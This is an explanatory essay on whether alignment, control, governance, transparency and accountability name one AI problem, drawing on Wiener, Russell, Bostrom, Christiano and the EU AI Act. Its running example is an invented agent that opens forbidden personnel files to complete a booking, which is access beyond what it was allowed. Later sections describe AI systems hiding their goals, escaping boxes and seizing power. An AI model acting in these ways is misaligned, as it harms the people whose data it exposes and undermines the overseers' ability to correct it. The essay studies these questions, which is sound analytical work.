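# Alignment, control, governance, transparency and accountability: whether AI's researchers, politicians and companies are describing one problem

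## The five words and the claim that they name one problem

Researchers, politicians and companies use the words alignment, control, governance, transparency and accountability for the difficulty of keeping capable AI systems in line with human interests. Some writers use the five words almost as synonyms, while others treat each as a separate problem with its own specialists and remedies. Whether they name one problem or several depends partly on what the words mean and partly on whether progress on one brings progress on the others.

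An invented case helps distinguish the five words. A company gives its staff an AI agent, a program that can do office chores by itself. An employee asks it to book travel to a conference. The airline's form requires a passport number, so the agent searches the company's shared drive, opens a folder of personnel files, finds the number and buys the ticket. In the process, it reads the files of forty other employees. Company policy barred the agent from that folder, but nobody had locked it.

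### Models, agents and principals

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a typed request, into outputs, such as text. Developers train it rather than writing out its behaviour by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training. The model first processes enormous quantities of text, images or audio, while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it (the "weights") to reduce its mistakes. Developers then refine the model, often by rewarding outputs they want and penalising outputs they do not. So the travel agent's model probably contains no line of code about leaving personnel files alone. Whether it leaves them alone depends on its training and on the instructions and restrictions the company adds.

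An AI agent is a model plus software that lets it plan, remember and use tools such as a web browser or a file system. If asked to plan a trip, a model on its own writes an itinerary, while an agent can also buy the ticket. A mistake in an itinerary does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent may act on its own mistake by buying the wrong ticket.

The company in the example almost certainly did not train the model itself, since Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers.

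Economists and lawyers have an older vocabulary for delegation. The principal delegates a task, and the agent, which may be a manager, an estate agent or a program, carries it out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to AI the account that the economists Jensen and Meckling gave in 1976. Whenever the agent's interests or information differ from the principal's, delegation has three costs: the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on assurances of good conduct ("bonding"), and the loss that remains because the agent still decides differently from how the principal would have. With an AI agent, the differences have two main sources. The principal cannot specify the objective completely, so an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly can close them unresolved. The agent also acts on information that the principal never sees. Tying pay to results,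 the standard remedy for managers, does not work on a program. The company sets the scope of the delegation through the access it grants, and wider access reduces the work of reviewing but leaves more that can go wrong.

In the travel case, it is not obvious who the principal is. The employee gave the instruction, the company wrote the policy, and the developer trained the model to follow some instructions and refuse others.

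### The words and the people who use them

Two research communities supply much of the vocabulary, and both took shape from the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). The AI safety community works mainly on preventing severe harm from increasingly capable AI systems. Its researchers ask whether a trained system pursues the objective its designers meant, and how people could supervise a system that outperforms them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that this community has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own. Most of its peer-reviewed technical work appears at general conferences on machine learning and language processing, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026), and much of the newest work circulates as preprints and blog posts. The AI ethics community works mainly on fairness, justice and the harms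 of AI systems already in use. Its researchers ask whom a system disadvantages, whose interests its objective represents and who is responsible for the damage. Their main venues are two conferences, AIES (on AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency). These labels are rough. Johnson (2026) notes in *Measuring the Machine* that alignment research sometimes counts as a third camp, and several studies have tried to measure how far apart the camps are.

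Even specialists do not share definitions. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Its glossary defines alignment and control, but a note below it says that other authors use non-equivalent definitions. The glossary has no entries for governance, transparency or accountability because the document covers technical research and excludes policy research. Plain working definitions are still possible.

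Alignment means that what an AI system does or aims at matches a stated target, such as its user's intentions or a society's values. Writers disagree about what the target should be, and the travel case shows why they have to name one, because the agent did what the employee wanted, which the company had forbidden. An alignment researcher would ask which of them the agent was supposed to match. She would also ask whether it had failed to apply the policy to this folder, or whether its training had given company policy too little weight relative to finishing the job.

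Control is the ability of people to constrain, correct or stop an AI system, whatever the system aims at. An engineer concerned with control cares less about why the agent went looking than about the unlocked folder, and asks whether the company could have kept the agent out and whether anybody had a chance to notice the search and halt it. Two of the ten principles for AI agents in the companion report to the Singapore document concern control: least privilege, which means granting an agent only the access its task needs, and interruptibility. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer constrain, correct or stop an AI system. The travel case is far from that, because the company can cancel the agent's account the same afternoon. The literature on loss of control is often vague about what people would be losing, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that much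 of it never defines control.

Governance means the rules, institutions and decision procedures that determine how people develop and use AI. A company lawyer would ask who decided to connect the agent to the shared drive, whether anybody had to approve that, and why no one had turned a written policy into a permission setting. A legislator might ask whether the law should have required that setting.

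Transparency is the availability of information about an AI system or its developer to a particular audience. For example, the IT department may be able to read a complete log of the files the agent opened, but the forty colleagues cannot. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings in terms people can understand, is one kind of transparency. It might help to explain why the agent opened the folder, but it would not tell a customer how the developer tested the model. Bengio and colleagues use a separate term, institutional transparency, for what organisations disclose about matters such as testing.

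Accountability means that someone must explain their conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. The forty colleagues would ask who must do that here. The employee only wanted a ticket, the IT manager followed the vendor's setup guide, the company had a policy, and the developer never saw the drive.

Each of the five words names a property, but they differ in what has that property, what standard people judge it by, and who has to secure it. In the travel case, the differences are roughly as follows.

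| Word | A property of what? | Judged by what standard? | Secured by whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The agent's behaviour or aims | A named target: the employee's wishes, the company's policy, or wider values | The developer through training, the company through its instructions |
| Control | The position of people in relation to the agent | Whether they can restrict, correct or stop it in time | The company's engineers, with tools from the developer |
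| Governance | The company, the industry or the state | Whether rules exist, settle the matter and bind in practice | Managers, legislators, regulators |
| Transparency | The information that is open to some audience | Whether that audience can get it and use it | Whoever holds the information |
| Accountability | A relation between people or organisations | Whether someone has to explain and can face consequences | Courts, regulators and others with power over that someone |

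Only alignment is clearly a property of the machine, but that alone does not show that the five words name five problems. One infection can cause both a patient's fever and a town's outbreak. It is harder to say who secures what. According to the Singapore companion report, responsibility for the risks of AI agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, and none of them can make agents reliable and secure alone.

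### Three strengths of the claim

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, come close to asserting that the words name one problem. They argue that safety researchers frame alignment as a problem of control and ethics researchers frame it as a problem of justice, and that the two views complete each other because a truly safe system must be just and a just system must be controllable. They also pair transparency with interpretability, since both deal with the opacity of models, and accountability with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems that are hard for people to check), since both deal with reliable human supervision. These pairings suggest an overlap but leave open how large it is. Supervising a complex system well, for example, is a different task from establishing who is legally responsible for the harm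 it does. The one-problem claim therefore needs splitting into a weak, a middle and a strong form.

On the weak form, the five words concern the same situation, in which people hand work to a capable system whose behaviour they can neither fully specify nor fully watch. The travel case fits, since all five words apply to a single booking. A central use of one of the words where no such situation exists would count against the weak form. For example, a novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained its model on her books is asking for transparency, and her question would make sense even if nobody ever delegated anything to the model. If most uses of a word were like this, the weak form would fail for that word. Even if the weak form holds, it does not establish much, since a fire brigade, an insurer and a building inspector can all deal with the same house fire and have different jobs.

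The middle form is that the problems have the same structure, so that a description of one would fit the others if the names were changed. The obvious candidate for that structure is delegation from a principal to an agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses it to characterise the alignment problem. The paper draws on economics for the point that agents know things their principals do not, and on the law of agency for questions of authority, loyalty and further delegation. To refute the middle form, a critic would have to show that one of the five problems lacks an essential part of this structure. The travel case suggests that accountability may be such a problem. The forty colleagues have the strongest complaint, but they are not principals in this transaction because they delegated nothing to the agent in it. If accountability is largely owed to people in their position, a theory of principals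 and agents leaves out the people who matter most to accountability.

The strong form claims that progress on one problem is progress on the others. The middle form does not imply this, because problems that share a mechanism can still need separate solutions. The strong form is a causal claim, and evidence against it would be a case in which people improve one thing while another stays the same or gets worse. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that a system perfectly aligned with its developer will remain controllable, which favours the strong form. But it also argues that sufficient safety measures might keep an unaligned system under control, and that alignment with the developer can reduce the user's control, because the system may refuse what the user asks. In the travel case, locking the folder would improve control but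 leave the agent just as disposed to search wherever it can. Training the agent never to open personnel files might make it refuse a personnel manager who is entitled to see them.

These examples don't refute the strong form if it claims only that progress on one problem usually brings progress on the others. A single clear counterexample would refute the claim that it always does, but the weaker claim allows some exceptions, so the dispute would be about how common they are. The answer may also depend on how capable the systems are. The same paper qualifies its own argument by noting that people dispute whether any safety measures would suffice for highly capable systems. If none would, people could not have control of those systems without alignment, and the two problems would be much more closely connected than they are for a travel agent.

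### What turns on the answer

Whether the strong form is true matters for how research is funded. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the tension between the safety and ethics communities as a struggle over scarce attention, preparedness and funding, which influences the risks that governments and firms prioritise and the remedies they develop. If the strong form is true, a funder could back whichever line of research moves fastest and expect the benefits to spread. If only the weak form is true, a grant for alignment research may do nothing for the forty colleagues. The strong form would also greatly weaken a well-known complaint that Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, that concern with speculative catastrophes draws resources away from harms people already suffer, because work on the catastrophes would then reduce the present harms too.

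The answer also affects whom governments consult. Johnson writes that governments around the world look to these researchers for guidance, and that the researchers' divisions affect research funding, access to the latest models and policy. A ministry that is told the travel case is a control failure will probably call in security engineers, but if it is told the case is an accountability failure, it is more likely to call in lawyers and the staff association, who will want different things.

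The remedy a law prescribes also depends on the diagnosis. For the travel case, a legislature could require better training of the model, tighter access rights, an approval procedure, a log open to the people whose files the agent reads, or compensation. If the strong form of the claim were true, the choice would matter less, because any remedy that worked would help with the rest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* seems to cast doubt on this. It says that many recent incidents were preventable with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms to make developers adopt them. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it comes from a document on technical research, whose contributors might have been expected to put more faith in better methods.

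## What alignment means and what is being aligned to what

Writers who call an AI system aligned differ on which part of the system they mean, such as its behaviour or its aims, and on what that part should match. They often do not specify the part or the target. Whether alignment is the same problem as control or governance depends a good deal on these two choices.

### From Wiener's warning to InstructGPT

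Concern about alignment predates the term. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) noted that draughts programs could already beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He expected trouble from machines that follow orders literally. An automated bottle factory ordered to maximise production could bankrupt its owner by making bottles he couldn't sell, and he might not realise this until six months after he should have stopped. Wiener also retold the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He concluded that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

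Wiener's warning about purpose applies when a machine works so fast that people don't have the information to intervene before it has finished. An owner who counted his stock every evening and could stop the line would lose a day's bottles at most. For Wiener, then, people would have to rely on getting the purpose right when they could not count on control.

The word "aligned" came into use in this sense in 2014. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for the website Edge, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) discussed machines that choose whatever scores highest on a "utility function", a formula for ranking outcomes. In a passage that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford reproduced, he warned that this function "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". In another piece for Edge, he suggested that machines could infer what people value by watching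 them. A domestic robot that sees its owner make coffee learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances, but doesn't come to want coffee itself. Russell had in mind household robots and self-driving cars as well as superhuman machines.

In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares and Fallenstein used "aligned" only for machines smarter than people, meaning that the machine "reliably pursues beneficial goals". To build one, designers would have to specify beneficial goals, build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, and make sure that it cooperates while they correct their mistakes. The last of these is close to what other writers call control. Soares and Fallenstein also doubted that testing could show a system to be aligned. They cited an experiment in which a search algorithm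 had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, and instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up the signals of nearby computers. It would never have found that solution in a simulation that contained only the parts the researchers thought relevant.

The phrase "AI alignment" dates from around 2016, according to *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper on the competing priorities that now share the label. At first, researchers used the term for work on highly advanced future systems, and academics and companies took it up over the next few years. *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018) surveyed the literature and found no single accepted definition.

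One definition that had gained some ground by then was deliberately narrow. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, called an AI aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He later used the more specific name "intent alignment" in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition covers an assistant's motives but not its knowledge or skill. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when in fact she prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to do what she wanted, even though it was wrong about what that was. Teaching it more about her would make it a better assistant without making it any more aligned.

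Christiano had earlier used the term "control problem", following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and dropped it partly because some people disliked it. He also saw a difference in meaning. The control problem is how to cope with an AI whose preferences may differ from its operator's, and alignment addresses this by preventing the difference from arising. Locking the AI in a secure box would be another approach, but it falls outside his definition of alignment.

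Christiano conceded that the definition was extremely imprecise. It isn't clear what "trying" means for a trained model. It can't mean pursuing whatever the training rewarded, since evolution selected human beings for reproductive success and few people make that their aim. He found "what H wants" even harder to define. Such a narrow definition also has a drawback. If the travel agent sincerely but wrongly believed that its employer wanted the booking made by any available route, it was aligned under this definition even while it read the files of forty employees. Christiano accepts this sort of consequence and says that an aligned AI can make moral errors, but the employees might object that the definition leaves out their interests.

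In 2022 OpenAI published a paper on InstructGPT, a language model it had trained to follow instructions using reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer. Further training then pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. The paper, as quoted by Jha and colleagues, said that language models could produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text: "In other words, these models are not aligned with their users". This usage makes any false answer a failure of alignment, whereas Christiano's makes a false answer that comes from ignorance a failure of ability. Jha and colleagues treat InstructGPT as perhaps the most notable case of a wider change, in which researchers came to use "alignment" to mean getting a language model to behave as its users or developers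 wish.

### Five targets for one request

Even when the target is what one user wants, we still have to specify which of her wants, or which facts about her, count. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguished between instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann 2026) describes the list as running from narrow, task-specific objectives to broad and contested values. Suppose the employee in the travel case types, "Book me the cheapest flight to the conference."

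- **Instructions** are what she literally asked for. The cheapest flight changes planes twice and lands an hour after her talk, and an agent aligned with her instructions books it.
- **Intentions** are what she meant. She wanted the cheapest flight that would get her there in time, so the agent pays a little more.
- **Preferences** are what she would choose, as far as her past choices show. She asks for the cheapest flight every time and then pays extra to fly direct, so the agent books a direct flight.
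- **Interests** are what would be good for her. She has travelled for three weeks running and is exhausted, and the organisers would let her speak by video. The agent suggests that she stay at home.
- **Values** are what she, or her society, thinks right. There is a train that would cut the emissions, and there is a folder of personnel files that the agent has no business opening.

An agent at the top of this list can do as much damage as the monkey's paw. Further down, the agent needs to know more about her and has more reason to overrule her. An assistant that refuses to book anything because she needs a rest may well be serving her interests, but she would probably still want to get rid of it. Christiano's definition falls somewhere around intentions and preferences, though an agent can meet it while being mistaken about both.

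Aligning AI with human values is also difficult because people's values differ. An employee may not care about the privacy of her colleagues' files or about company policy, even though her colleagues and the company do. Russell said in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* that nobody he knows in the field believes there is a single universal set of human values to put into machines.

### Three things to align

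Gabriel classifies the possible targets of alignment. Jha and colleagues argue that researchers also disagree about what they are trying to align, and they distinguish three concepts.

The first, which they call task reliability, concerns whether particular, measurable behaviours of a system match what its developers intend. Researchers who work on it train language models to follow instructions or make up fewer false statements, or train vision models to describe pictures accurately. In this sense, a system is misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output possible, so a weak chess program is misaligned. That makes alignment very hard to distinguish from capability. The travel agent got the ticket, so it did well on this measure unless its developers intended it to stay out of barred folders.

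Social judiciousness concerns whether a system in use among people meets some moral or social standard from outside the project. A system is misaligned if it creates, perpetuates or worsens undesirable trends in society. A recommender system (software that picks the next video or post) may maximise clicks, as its designers wanted, and still be misaligned in this sense because it encourages addiction or polarises its audience. Studying the model alone would not reveal this, since the harm depends on who uses it and how. Jha and colleagues distinguish two sources of such harm. A model can absorb prejudice from unrepresentative training data, or powerful people can use a well-functioning model for bad ends. More representative data would help only with the first. They also point out that researchers with these worries don't always use the word alignment. In the travel agent example, this is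 the kind of alignment that involves the forty colleagues.

Takeover avoidance concerns future systems at or above human ability. Alignment here applies to the system's objective, meaning the state of the world it works to bring about, and any objective counts as aligned if it doesn't lead the system to seize power from people. The standard illustration, which Christiano also used in his interview, is an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible while humanity wants to flourish. The argument is that a capable system with the wrong objective would have reason to hide it until people could no longer interfere, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of alignment. These systems don't exist yet, so researchers study substitutes, such as the apparent goals or preferences of present models. They might therefore be interested in the travel agent if its search through the shared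 drive came from a general tendency to take whatever access it could find.

An obvious objection is that all three concepts are parts of one larger ideal. Jha and colleagues call this "simply implausible", because no single ideal could unify the concepts if some measures advance one and set back another. This seems too quick. A drug can help the heart and damage the kidneys, yet the condition of both organs is still part of health. Such conflicts do mean that a researcher who reports progress on "alignment" still has to say whether the work helps or hurts the other two concepts. How often the concepts conflict in practice is a separate question, and Jha and colleagues grant that some work, such as filtering training data, can serve several of them at once.

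They are more convincing when they deny that the disagreement is only about values. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so most researchers who give it low priority must think it unlikely. If that is right, agreement about what machines should value would leave much of the dispute unresolved.

The ambiguity has practical consequences too. Jha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent, but does not distinguish between these concepts when it discusses evaluation. An auditor checking a model's alignment could test it for demographic bias or for the ability to copy itself onto other computers. Passing one of these tests is little evidence that the model would pass the other.

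### Six problems under one label

Two years earlier, an informal essay that Jha helped to write had divided the territory more finely. It found six problems that at least some people call the alignment problem:

1. avoiding a takeover by AI agents
2. making the reasoning of AI systems intelligible to people
3. making them good at solving problems as specified
4. ensuring that they strengthen human agency and don't erode it
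5. getting advanced agents to learn what people value
6. ensuring that AI leads to desirable outcomes for society in the long run

Avoiding takeover and solving problems as specified reappear in the later paper as takeover avoidance and task reliability. Human agency and long-run outcomes fit roughly under social judiciousness, although that concept is mainly about avoiding bad trends. The other two, learning what people value and intelligible reasoning, have no place of their own in the later scheme. The first is a possible means to several of the ends on the list. The second is the subject of interpretability, so it belongs to transparency as much as to alignment. Some of the overlap among the five terms said to describe one problem therefore comes from using "alignment" loosely. If "alignment" includes interpretability by definition, then the claim that progress in interpretability is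 progress in alignment follows from the definition and is not an empirical finding.

The essay objected that talk of *the* alignment problem hides a theory about how these problems relate. For instance, some researchers have assumed that an agent that had learned human values would not try to take over and would also bring about a good future. If so, value learning would solve most of the problems on the list. But an agent can understand what people value without caring about it, so the assumption needs an argument, and talking as if there were a single problem lets people skip that argument.

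Some defend the breadth of "alignment" by comparing the term with "ethics". Someone who studies ethics may work out rules for allocating donor organs or ask whether moral statements can be true at all. The word still gives a listener some idea of their work, and nobody proposes to abolish it. This is a convincing defence of "alignment" as the name of a field, because universities and funders need names for groups of related problems, and "alignment" is narrower than "ethics".

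It works less well when people treat alignment as something to finish. Nobody delays a policy until ethics has been solved, but MIRI argues, in a statement that Großmann quotes, that AI development should stop until the alignment problem has been solved. A government following this advice would need to know which of the six problems had to be solved before development could resume.

### Whether alignment is well defined

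Großmann, who works at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues that alignment is not a well-defined property. People can judge it by a system's effects or against a target specified beforehand, and he finds serious problems with both approaches.

Judging alignment by results makes it impossible to test a claim that a system is misaligned. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and "intention" may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. After almost any accident, somebody can therefore say that the outcome was unintended and that the system was misaligned. If every bad outcome proves misalignment, no aligned system could have an accident, and calling a system misaligned means only that something went wrong.

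Großmann illustrates this with an AI system that invents the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, the system would have done well. If Transformers later contributed to terrible harm, judging by results would make the system misaligned in retrospect, and it isn't clear how many years anyone should wait before deciding. He draws a comparison with negligence law, where courts consider whether a person acted reasonably given what was knowable at the time. He thinks alignment must be judged the same way, against a target set before anyone looks at the outcome.

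Results can also make misaligned behaviour look acceptable. If nothing leaks from the personnel files and the forty colleagues never hear of the search, judging the travel agent by harm would probably clear it. The agent would still be at fault under the company's policy, which existed before it opened the folder. Großmann notes that recent definitions from OpenAI and from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, take this second approach and class unauthorised or deceptive behaviour as misalignment whether or not it does harm.

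The most familiar difficulty with fixing the target beforehand is that somebody has to choose it while people disagree. Pooling everyone's preferences doesn't avoid the choice. Großmann cites work showing that standard methods for combining preferences into a single score can violate basic rules of consistency. Even a modest aim such as removing prejudice from a model takes judgement. A 2016 method removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" from a program's representation of words but kept the one between "queen" and "female", which required its designers to decide which associations were stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning.

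It is also hard to know what people want and what an action will lead to. Russell's robot would learn what its owner wants from his behaviour, but a man who makes coffee every morning may be trying to give it up. An AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target looks harmless, but the same help could be dangerous if a new pathogen relies on a closely related interaction. The human values that AI is meant to match may also change, and AI may help change them, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". If years of dealing with AI agents made people more willing to let machines make decisions, a system could come to match human values partly by changing them.

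These difficulties are real, but most of them concern the choice of a target, and they don't make alignment impossible to define once a target is chosen. If a company has a written rule that its agent must not open personnel files, whether the agent complies is a factual question. Großmann himself accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. His argument is strongest against people who speak of alignment with human values without saying whose values they mean.

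The argument has less force against somebody who cares only about takeover, since few people dispute that a takeover would be bad. Großmann considers a version of this reply, that alignment is meant to prevent catastrophes and not every ill effect of AI. He answers that this assumes people can identify catastrophic risks in advance, which they often can't in a complicated society. His answer is fair for slow disasters that build up through many small changes, but it is less persuasive for an agent that disables its own off switch, because people can recognise that danger beforehand.

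Gabriel and Keeling offered a different reply in 2025. As Großmann reports it, they accept that people will continue to hold conflicting values. They propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process, so that nobody has to discover the one correct set of values first. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct value system, but he argues that it moves the problem, because somebody now has to say what makes a process fair.

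He is right that the proposal moves the problem, though that may still be progress. People who disagree bitterly about how to live often accept the same election result or court ruling, and they have centuries of practice at arguing about whether such procedures are fair. They have no comparable way to settle which values are correct. But the proposal does affect the one-problem claim. If the right target is whatever a fair process produces, engineers cannot tell whether a system is aligned until some institution has run that process and people have accepted its authority to do so, and setting up such an institution is a task for governance.

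## What control means, from oversight of a system to loss of control

Control is appealing largely because people who cannot agree on what an AI system should aim at may still agree that somebody must be able to stop it. An off switch should work whatever the system's aims are. But the word "control" has at least four uses, and each relates differently to alignment. Philosophers write about "the control problem", some safety researchers work on "AI control", laws require human oversight, and governments list "loss of control" among the risks they want developers to manage.

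### The control problem

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to popularize the phrase "control problem". *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar, 2016) quotes his definition of it as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do". A superintelligence here is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in many general fields. Under Bostrom's definition, anything that affects the machine's conduct counts as control, including the choice of its goals.

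Bostrom described the problem in terms of principals and agents. The sponsor of an AI project has the ordinary worry that the people it hires will act in their own interest. The developers have a newer worry, that the machine they build will not do what they want. Good behaviour in tests can't rule this out, since the machine might be hiding its goals.

Instead, Bostrom described two groups of methods. "Capability control" limits what the machine can do. Developers might cut it off from the outside world ("boxing"), restrict its information, or set hidden tests that shut it down if it does something forbidden. "Motivation selection" shapes the machine's goals. Developers might write rules for it, give it goals so modest that it has no reason to meddle, or have it work out for itself what people value. In the travel case, locking the personnel folder would be capability control, and training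 the agent to leave personnel files alone would be motivation selection. According to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Bostrom thought developers would have to apply either kind of method before a machine became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be too late.

Most researchers would now call motivation selection "alignment". Alignment is therefore a part of control in Bostrom's sense, and it is the part he relied on most. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of his argument from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reports his conclusion that people need to control superintelligent systems by designing their values. He concluded this because he doubted that confining a machine to a box would work. The machine might talk its keeper into letting it out, or generate radio waves just by shuffling the electrons in its circuits. A box tight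 enough to prevent this would also block the answers that people built the machine to get.

In slides for a later talk, Bostrom (2017) still treated governance as separate from the control problem, listing "solve scalable control" and "solve AI governance problem" as two tasks.

Agar accepts that people could do little about a superintelligence that had formed the goal of wiping them out, but he denies that this is a reason to expect one to form it. He argues that Bostrom's stories of escape show only what could happen if a superintelligence had such a goal, and that the case for delaying research needs evidence that AI is heading towards one. He expected ordinary progress in AI to solve the control problem, as battery designers keep extending the range of electric cars, because machines were acquiring agency gradually. His example was Watson, the IBM computer that beat the best human players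 of *Jeopardy!* in 2011, which could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan and make a trip there. AI agents can now plan the trip and buy the ticket, so anyone using Agar's argument today must rely on his further claim that machines will probably acquire such abilities in a human-friendly way.

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) has "the Problem of Control" in its subtitle. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes the problem as keeping power, forever, over entities far more powerful than ourselves, and traces it to a 1951 lecture by Alan Turing. He explains it, much as Wiener did, as a problem of alignment, because developers give machines fixed objectives and may specify them wrongly. His remedy is a machine that pursues people's objectives but remains uncertain what they are, which extends his earlier idea of a robot that learns its owner's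 values by watching the owner.

A small calculation shows why such a machine would have reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose the travel agent puts the chance that the office manager would welcome a search of the shared drive at 70 per cent. A welcome search is worth 10 to him and an unwelcome one is worth −20. Searching straight away is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent announces the search and leaves the manager free to switch it off, he will do so only when the search is unwelcome, and the average rises to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. In general, if an action has an uncertain value U to the person, then

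E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over what the machine thinks possible. The left side is the value of letting the person decide, and the right side is the best the machine can do by deciding alone.

The result assumes that the person knows what he wants and uses the switch accordingly. A machine that was already certain of U would gain nothing by waiting for him, and one that predicted he would use the switch carelessly might do better to ignore him. It also matters who holds the switch. The employee who wanted her ticket would probably have let the search go ahead, and Russell counts decisions that affect several people among the open problems. Still, in his design people can switch the machine off because of the machine's objective, so control comes from alignment.

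### Control without alignment

Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues gave "control" a narrower meaning in *AI Control* (2023). The research programme of that name aims to keep people safe from an AI system even if it is not aligned.

Here alignment is an alternative to control. A bank can hire honest cashiers, and it can also count the tills every night, which offers some protection if a cashier is dishonest. To show that a system is aligned, researchers have to find out what it aims at, whereas to show that people control it in Greenblatt's sense, they have to find out what it could do if its aims were bad. That is still hard, but it doesn't require knowing the system's actual aims.

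The weakness of this approach is that people must be able to judge the system's abilities. Bostrom's doubts about confining an AI apply to any system far more intelligent than the people controlling it, so success in controlling today's agents would be poor evidence that the same methods could contain a superintelligence.

The difference in usage matters for the strong form of the one-problem claim, as the loose use of "alignment" does. Better alignment is better control by definition if we use Bostrom's sense of the word. Under Greenblatt's definition, a laboratory could greatly improve its control without changing its models' aims, so whether the two kinds of work help each other is an empirical question.

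Some people in the field complain that control now dominates how researchers and developers think about alignment. They say the largest AI companies' safety plans consist mostly of monitoring, access limits and safeguards that grow stricter as models become more capable. They accept that any deployed system needs these measures, but object that a list of catastrophes to contain doesn't explain why systems fail. In their view, a criminal's misuse of a model and a model's own deception have different causes, yet both look like a lack of control, and nobody asks which failures a better-built system would avoid.

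The complaint seems right about research but less convincing about deployment. A company that has to decide this month whether to release a model cannot wait for a theory of why models deceive people, and ways to detect deception are useful without one. But models will keep deceiving people if funders pay only for detection.

### Human oversight in law and in war

Lawyers usually mean something more ordinary by control. In the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, which incorporates amendments up to July 2026, providers of "high-risk" systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the safeguards must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify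 them for the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output ("automation bias")
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

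Only the last two are powers to constrain, correct or stop the system. Understanding and interpretation are matters of transparency to the overseer, and the item on automation bias concerns the overseer's habits. A clerk may have every means of intervention the law requires, but has very little control if they approve 300 recommendations a day without reading them.

The drafters set a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that pick out a face in a crowd. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Because this rule restrains the organisation more than the machine, it is close to governance. It does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the double check is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do a person great harm in those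 settings, so the exception may remove the check where people need it most.

Article 14 does not specify what a system should aim at. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, come a little closer to Greenblatt's concern. One recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, provides that high-risk systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that they cannot override. This precaution only makes sense if the drafters thought a system might otherwise override its constraints. The travel agent would probably not count as high-risk, in which case Article 14 would not protect the forty colleagues.

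In the debate on autonomous weapons, the usual phrase is "meaningful human control". The word "meaningful" is there because human involvement alone is too easy to achieve. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is involved in every strike. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for control to be meaningful. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for it.

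Suppose an army sends a drone to destroy radar stations, and an ambulance stops beside one of them. The officer who launched the drone would hold fire because of the ambulance. If the drone cannot recognise an ambulance, or recognises it and attacks anyway, it fails the tracking condition, even if the officer had an abort button but didn't see the ambulance in time. If the drone does hold fire, but nobody in the chain really knows how it selects targets, it fails the tracing condition, although no one was hurt. This could happen if the officer trusted the manual and the manufacturer bought the targeting software from another firm.

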